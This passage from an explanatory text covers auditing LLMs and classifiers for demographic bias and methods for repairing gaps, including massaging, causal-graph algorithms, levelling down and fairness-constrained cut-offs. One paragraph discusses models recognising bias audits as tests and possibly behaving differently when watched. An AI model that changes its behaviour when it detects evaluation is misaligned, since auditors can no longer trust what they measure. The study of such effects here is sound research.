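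The value of a null result depends on the precision of the estimates. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared patients of four races and two sexes. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten. But the smaller study, of four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it can't show that those models pass at τ = 0.05. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The share of responses that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

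### Limits of paired audits

A model may give different answers to the same prompt. These random changes are equally likely to favour either group, so they don't bias the RD, but they increase the number of pairs with different decisions. GPT-oss-120b decided differently in 11.7% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, but there was almost no net gap between groups. Some of those differences may be real effects in opposite directions, and others may come from particular names or random variation. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group and rerunning unchanged prompts to separate these possibilities.

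Names are also a weak signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) studied models giving medical, salary and legal advice, with the user's race signalled by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations produced nearly identical answers for Black and white users, while dialect and labels often produced gaps. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that most models showed less net bias when a name implied the group than when a label stated it. Finding no gap with names therefore does not rule out discrimination against people whose group is clearer from other details.

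A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank the same application under four names, every model gave every name the same rank. When asked later what the request was for, the models described such comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so equal ranks don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. The models then identified it as a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no clear demographic gap. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect measured.

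An RD in selection rates can also miss changes in rank within a shortlist. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* found that changing candidates' identities moved them several places on average, even though the selection rates looked fair. This matters if an employer interviews only the first few people on the list.

Finally, changing only the name leaves out other differences between real applicants. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, and the models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones. A different model might penalise links to historically Black colleges and still pass an audit that changed only names. An auditor can find this kind of gap only by comparing the model's decisions on real applicants, both overall and among people with the same explanatory attributes.

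## Changing decisions to close the gap

A decision-maker who finds a gap can change a model's training data, its training method, or its decisions. Any of these changes can close one gap and open another in the opposite direction.

### Deleting the group attribute

The simplest repair is to delete gender from the records and train a model on the rest. This would work for the second admissions table, where the only other attributes are major and test score, so the model could learn only one admission rate for each combination. For low scorers in computer science that rate would be 31.5%, between the women's 30% and the men's 36%, and the conditional risk difference would be zero.

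Deleting gender fails if the records contain a proxy for it. Suppose they also list each applicant's school, and every applicant went to either a girls' school or a boys' school. A flexible model could learn that the university admitted 30% of low scorers from girls' schools and 36% of those from boys' schools, and all four gaps would return.

Proxies are usually weaker than this. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. A model could guess applicants' gender from attributes such as country of origin and field of interest only slightly better than chance (0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Even a weak proxy can reproduce part of a gap in a model's predictions.

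A stricter repair is to delete every attribute except the explanatory ones. People with the same major and score then always get the same prediction, but the model loses any legitimate information that the analyst did not think to list.

### Massaging and resampling

Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed two methods that remove only the unexplained part of a gap. In their example of a university where medicine and computer science both favour men, that part is ten of the 22 points.

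Local massaging divides the applicants in the records by programme, ranks them with a model, and changes the decisions nearest the borderline until both genders have the same admission rate in each programme. The target is the average of the two genders' original rates, which is 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science. In medicine, 40 rejected women become admitted and 10 admitted men become rejected. In computer science, 10 rejected women become admitted and 40 admitted men become rejected. The records still show 600 admissions, but men's overall rate falls from 41% to 36% and women's rises from 19% to 24%, leaving a 12-point difference, which is the explained part of the gap.

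Local preferential sampling changes which people are in the records without changing any decisions. To raise women's rate in medicine to 20%, it could delete 40 borderline women who were rejected and duplicate 40 who were admitted. For men, it deletes borderline applicants who were admitted and duplicates those who were rejected.

Both methods depend on the average being the right target. If the university had marked down women but not favored men, massaging would change 50 men's deserved admissions to rejections, and a model trained on the result would underrate men.

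### Repairs based on a causal graph

Zhang and colleagues apply their repairs within the subpopulations that the decision's direct causes define. Their first algorithm adjusts the probability of a positive decision for each group in each subpopulation. It uses quadratic programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum of squares under constraints:

minimise Σ β × (new rate − old rate)², with |RD| < τ in every subpopulation

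In the second admissions table, the weight β is the square of a group's share of all applicants. Among high scorers in computer science there are 300 women and 100 men, so a change in the women's admission rate is weighted nine times as heavily as the same change in the men's. The smallest weighted change that halves the ten-point gap lowers the women's rate from 50% to 49.5% and raises the men's from 40% to 44.5%. The algorithm then generates a new dataset from the adjusted probabilities. The guarantee applies only to those probabilities, because a random draw from them could reintroduce gaps by chance in small subpopulations.

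The second algorithm changes individual records. In each subpopulation where the gap exceeds τ, it picks people from the protected group at random and reverses the decisions about them. The number of changes is the group's size multiplied by (|RD| − τ), rounded up. Random selection keeps the decision unrelated to other earlier attributes once group and direct causes are fixed, so the causal graph remains valid. However, the algorithm may reject an outstanding applicant as readily as a borderline one.

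Zhang and colleagues compared these algorithms with the two local methods and with a version of deletion that shuffles the gender labels. These are the results with τ at 0.05:

| Method | Adult: records changed | Adult: subpopulations failing | Dutch census: records changed | Dutch census: subpopulations failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 139 of 376 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| Quadratic programming | 676 | none, by design | 8,776 | none, by design |
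| Changing individual records | 790 | none, by design | 8,838 | none, by design |
| Shuffling gender | 29,836 | not given | 31,908 | not given |
| Local massaging | 31,506 | 97 of 376 | 30,032 | 4 of 12 |
| Local preferential sampling | 14,962 | 108 of 376 | 19,998 | 8 of 12 |

The two new algorithms changed about 1% of the Adult records but 15% of the Dutch ones, where every subpopulation had a gap above the threshold τ. Raising τ from 0.025 to 0.10 reduced the number of Adult records changed by quadratic programming from 1,046 to 326.

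The comparison puts the local methods at a disadvantage. Žliobaitė and colleagues designed them for a single explanatory attribute, but Zhang and colleagues applied them to one attribute after another, and each correction can disturb the earlier ones. If an analyst treated each combination of direct causes as one value of a single attribute, local massaging would work on the same subpopulations as the new algorithms. The local methods are also designed to remove the whole unexplained gap, while the new algorithms only reduce it to τ. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing the right subpopulations than for any particular way of changing records.

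### Levelling down

As printed in the 2016 version of the paper, the record-changing algorithm alters only the protected group's records, even where that group is ahead. Its changes to the second admissions table, with women as the protected group and τ at 0.05, break down as follows:

- Computer science, low scores: 450 × 0.01 = 4.5, so five rejected women become admitted.
- Computer science, high scores: 300 × 0.05 = 15 admitted women become rejected.
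- Electrical engineering, low scores: the gap is exactly 0.05, so nothing changes.
- Electrical engineering, high scores: 300 × 0.05 = 15 admitted women become rejected.

Three of the four gaps are now exactly 0.05. The certifying algorithm counts a gap equal to τ as a failure, so the repaired data would need a few more changes to pass the paper's test.

The university could bring all the gaps down to 0.05 or less in other ways:

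| Repair | Women admitted | Men admitted | Total | Gain a place | Lose a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 705 | 234 | 939 | – | – |
| Change women's records only | 680 | 234 | 914 | 5 women | 30 women |
| Add places only | 710 | 244 | 954 | 5 women, 10 men | nobody |
| Exchange places | 699 | 240 | 939 | 2 women, 8 men | 8 women, 2 men |
| Quadratic programming (average) | 702 | 242 | 944 | about 9 men | about 3 women, 1 man |

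Among high scorers, the printed rule takes 30 places from women and gives none to men. This is levelling down, or reducing inequality by making some people worse off and no one better off. A shortage of places can't justify it, because the total number of places given falls by 25. Admitting ten more high-scoring men would narrow the same two gaps just as much. If the university had no extra places, it could exchange a few between women and men.

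Rejecting the 30 women would correct a mistake if the men's rate was correct and the university had been too generous to high-scoring women. The admission records don't show which rate was correct, and the algorithm doesn't test this, since the label alone determines whose records it changes.

These changes affect training data, so no student loses a place directly. But a model trained on the altered records would admit fewer high-scoring women.

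### Training under a limit on the gap

Instead of repairing the records, a developer can look for the most accurate model whose absolute gap stays within a limit. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the form of the best possible model when it may use group membership. It estimates each person's probability of being qualified and applies a different cut-off to each group:

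unprotected cut-off = ½ + t / (2 p(s0))

protected cut-off = ½ − t / (2 p(s1))

Here p(s0) and p(s1) are the groups' shares of the population, and t is the smallest adjustment that brings the overall gap within the limit. The value of t is zero if the gap is already within the limit and negative if the protected group is ahead by more than the limit.

Suppose 80% of applicants are unprotected and t is 0.04. The cut-offs are then 52.5% for unprotected applicants and 40% for protected ones. Accepting a protected applicant at the cut-off adds 0.2 expected errors, while rejecting an unprotected one there adds only 0.05. The first change justifies four times as many added errors because the protected group is a quarter of the size of the unprotected group, so one decision moves its acceptance rate four times as far. Zeng and colleagues also prove that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy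 by at least as much as the one before, because the model changes the most doubtful decisions first and clearer ones later.

In a 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues extended such rules to several groups at once, including cases where group membership isn't available to the model. The model must then use the probability that a person with given attributes belongs to each group.

Who gains and who loses also depends on whether the model can use group membership. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire* that when it can, the optimal rule never lowers the acceptance rate of the group that was behind or raises that of the group that was ahead. The people accepted from the group that was behind are then less likely to be qualified on average, which may make that group look riskier later. Some qualified people in the group that was ahead are no longer accepted, which raises the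 concern about reverse discrimination.

If the model can't see group membership, both groups' rates may fall. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who is more likely than not to repay:

| Occupation | Unprotected applicants | Protected applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | 400 | 100 | 55% |
| Office work | 300 | 300 | 80% |
| Seasonal work | 300 | 600 | 10% |

The decision rule accepts building and office workers, who make up 70% of unprotected applicants and 40% of protected ones. If the rule may use only occupation, rejecting all building workers closes the gap with the fewest extra errors. The acceptance rate falls to 30% for both groups, with 50 extra errors. If the rule may also use group membership, it can close the gap by rejecting only 300 of the unprotected building workers. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 40%, with 30 extra errors.

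The 100 protected building workers are what Yang, Chang and Chen call "masked" candidates, because their attributes are more typical of the other group. A rule that doesn't use group membership penalises them along with the people they resemble. In other populations such a rule raises both groups' rates. Accepting the seasonal workers would also close the lender's gap, but would cause 720 extra errors.

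### Equal outcomes through unequal treatment

Lipton and colleagues had raised a similar objection to methods that use group membership during training but hide it from the finished model. Such a model can reduce the gap only through attributes related to group membership, even though it treats people with identical attributes the same way and so seems to avoid disparate treatment.

They illustrate this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers hired entirely on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and five for women. Women also had longer hair. An ordinary model was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. A model trained to equalise the rates without gender as an input hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but was only 74% accurate because it rewarded long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom past employers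 would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the real master's applicants. The programme had admitted women and men at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a gap by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a model with a limit on the gap. Of the 43 applicants it newly rejected, five were women, all with attributes more typical of male applicants. Separate cut-offs for women and men gave a ratio of admission rates of 78.3%, against 77.6% for the model, at the same accuracy. The separate cut-offs made the rates nearly equal with less than one percentage point of further accuracy loss.

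Lipton and colleagues conclude that using group membership openly is better than using it indirectly. Separate cut-offs for each group preserve the ranking within it, and people can see and debate them. The developer can also add a condition that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. Indirect use is not obviously more lawful, because if the other attributes reveal gender completely, a powerful enough model can reproduce any rule based on gender without taking gender as an input.

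But separate cut-offs are themselves a difference in treatment, which the law often forbids and a conditional risk difference would detect.

The severity of the conflict depends on which gap the developer wants to close. In the second admissions table, the university can remove every conditional gap by treating applicants equally, with one admission rate for everyone with the same major and score. The first table has no conditional gaps, so closing its overall gap without changing who applies where means favouring women within a major or admitting more people to the major that women prefer. A limit on the overall gap can therefore introduce disparate treatment into a model's decisions, while a limit on the gaps within well-chosen subpopulations reduces it.

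### Guessing which group is behind

A repair method also needs information about which group to help, and an absolute gap doesn't provide it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a method picks the group without this information. The paper studies early-warning systems, which predict whether new students will complete their programmes so that advisers can contact those at risk. Colleges often buy these systems and can adjust only the predictions. The researchers built a stand-in model from the records of a public college in Ontario and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions for 42,138 students.

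The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. Two of the six methods, as the researchers had implemented them, assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, so both methods helped the group that was already ahead:

| Adjustment | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Difference in points |
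|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 75.6% | 16 |
| Changing borderline predictions in favour of the smaller group | 92.1% | 71.3% | 21 |
| Correcting predictions that seem biased against the smaller group | 95.6% | 75.6% | 20 |
| Separate cut-offs aimed at a 50% rate for each group | 43.6% | 47.0% | −3 |

The researchers then reran the first two methods, treating the group with the lower rate as disadvantaged. The first narrowed the difference to about 9 points. The second made no changes, because its other steps also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

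The separate cut-offs nearly closed the overall difference but created a larger one in the opposite direction among students who went on to succeed. Before the adjustment, the model correctly predicted success for 98% of the successful international students and 92% of the domestic ones. Afterwards, the figures were 50% for international students and 63% for domestic students. The adjusted model would also have flagged about half of all students, far more than the advisers could contact.

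A prediction of success may not be the positive decision here, because a student who is wrongly predicted to succeed gets no call from an adviser. The second method raised the share of struggling international students that the system missed from 56% to 77%, so the students it was supposed to favour may have been worse off. Another method almost equalised the rates at which it recognised successful women and men by predicting success for nearly everyone, but the share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments like this, which improve the reported measure while errors persist or get worse.

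The study covers one college and a simulated vendor system, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. The mistake about group size could occur wherever a minority has the higher rate. A college can avoid it by checking the signed gap before choosing a repair and asking which prediction benefits a student.
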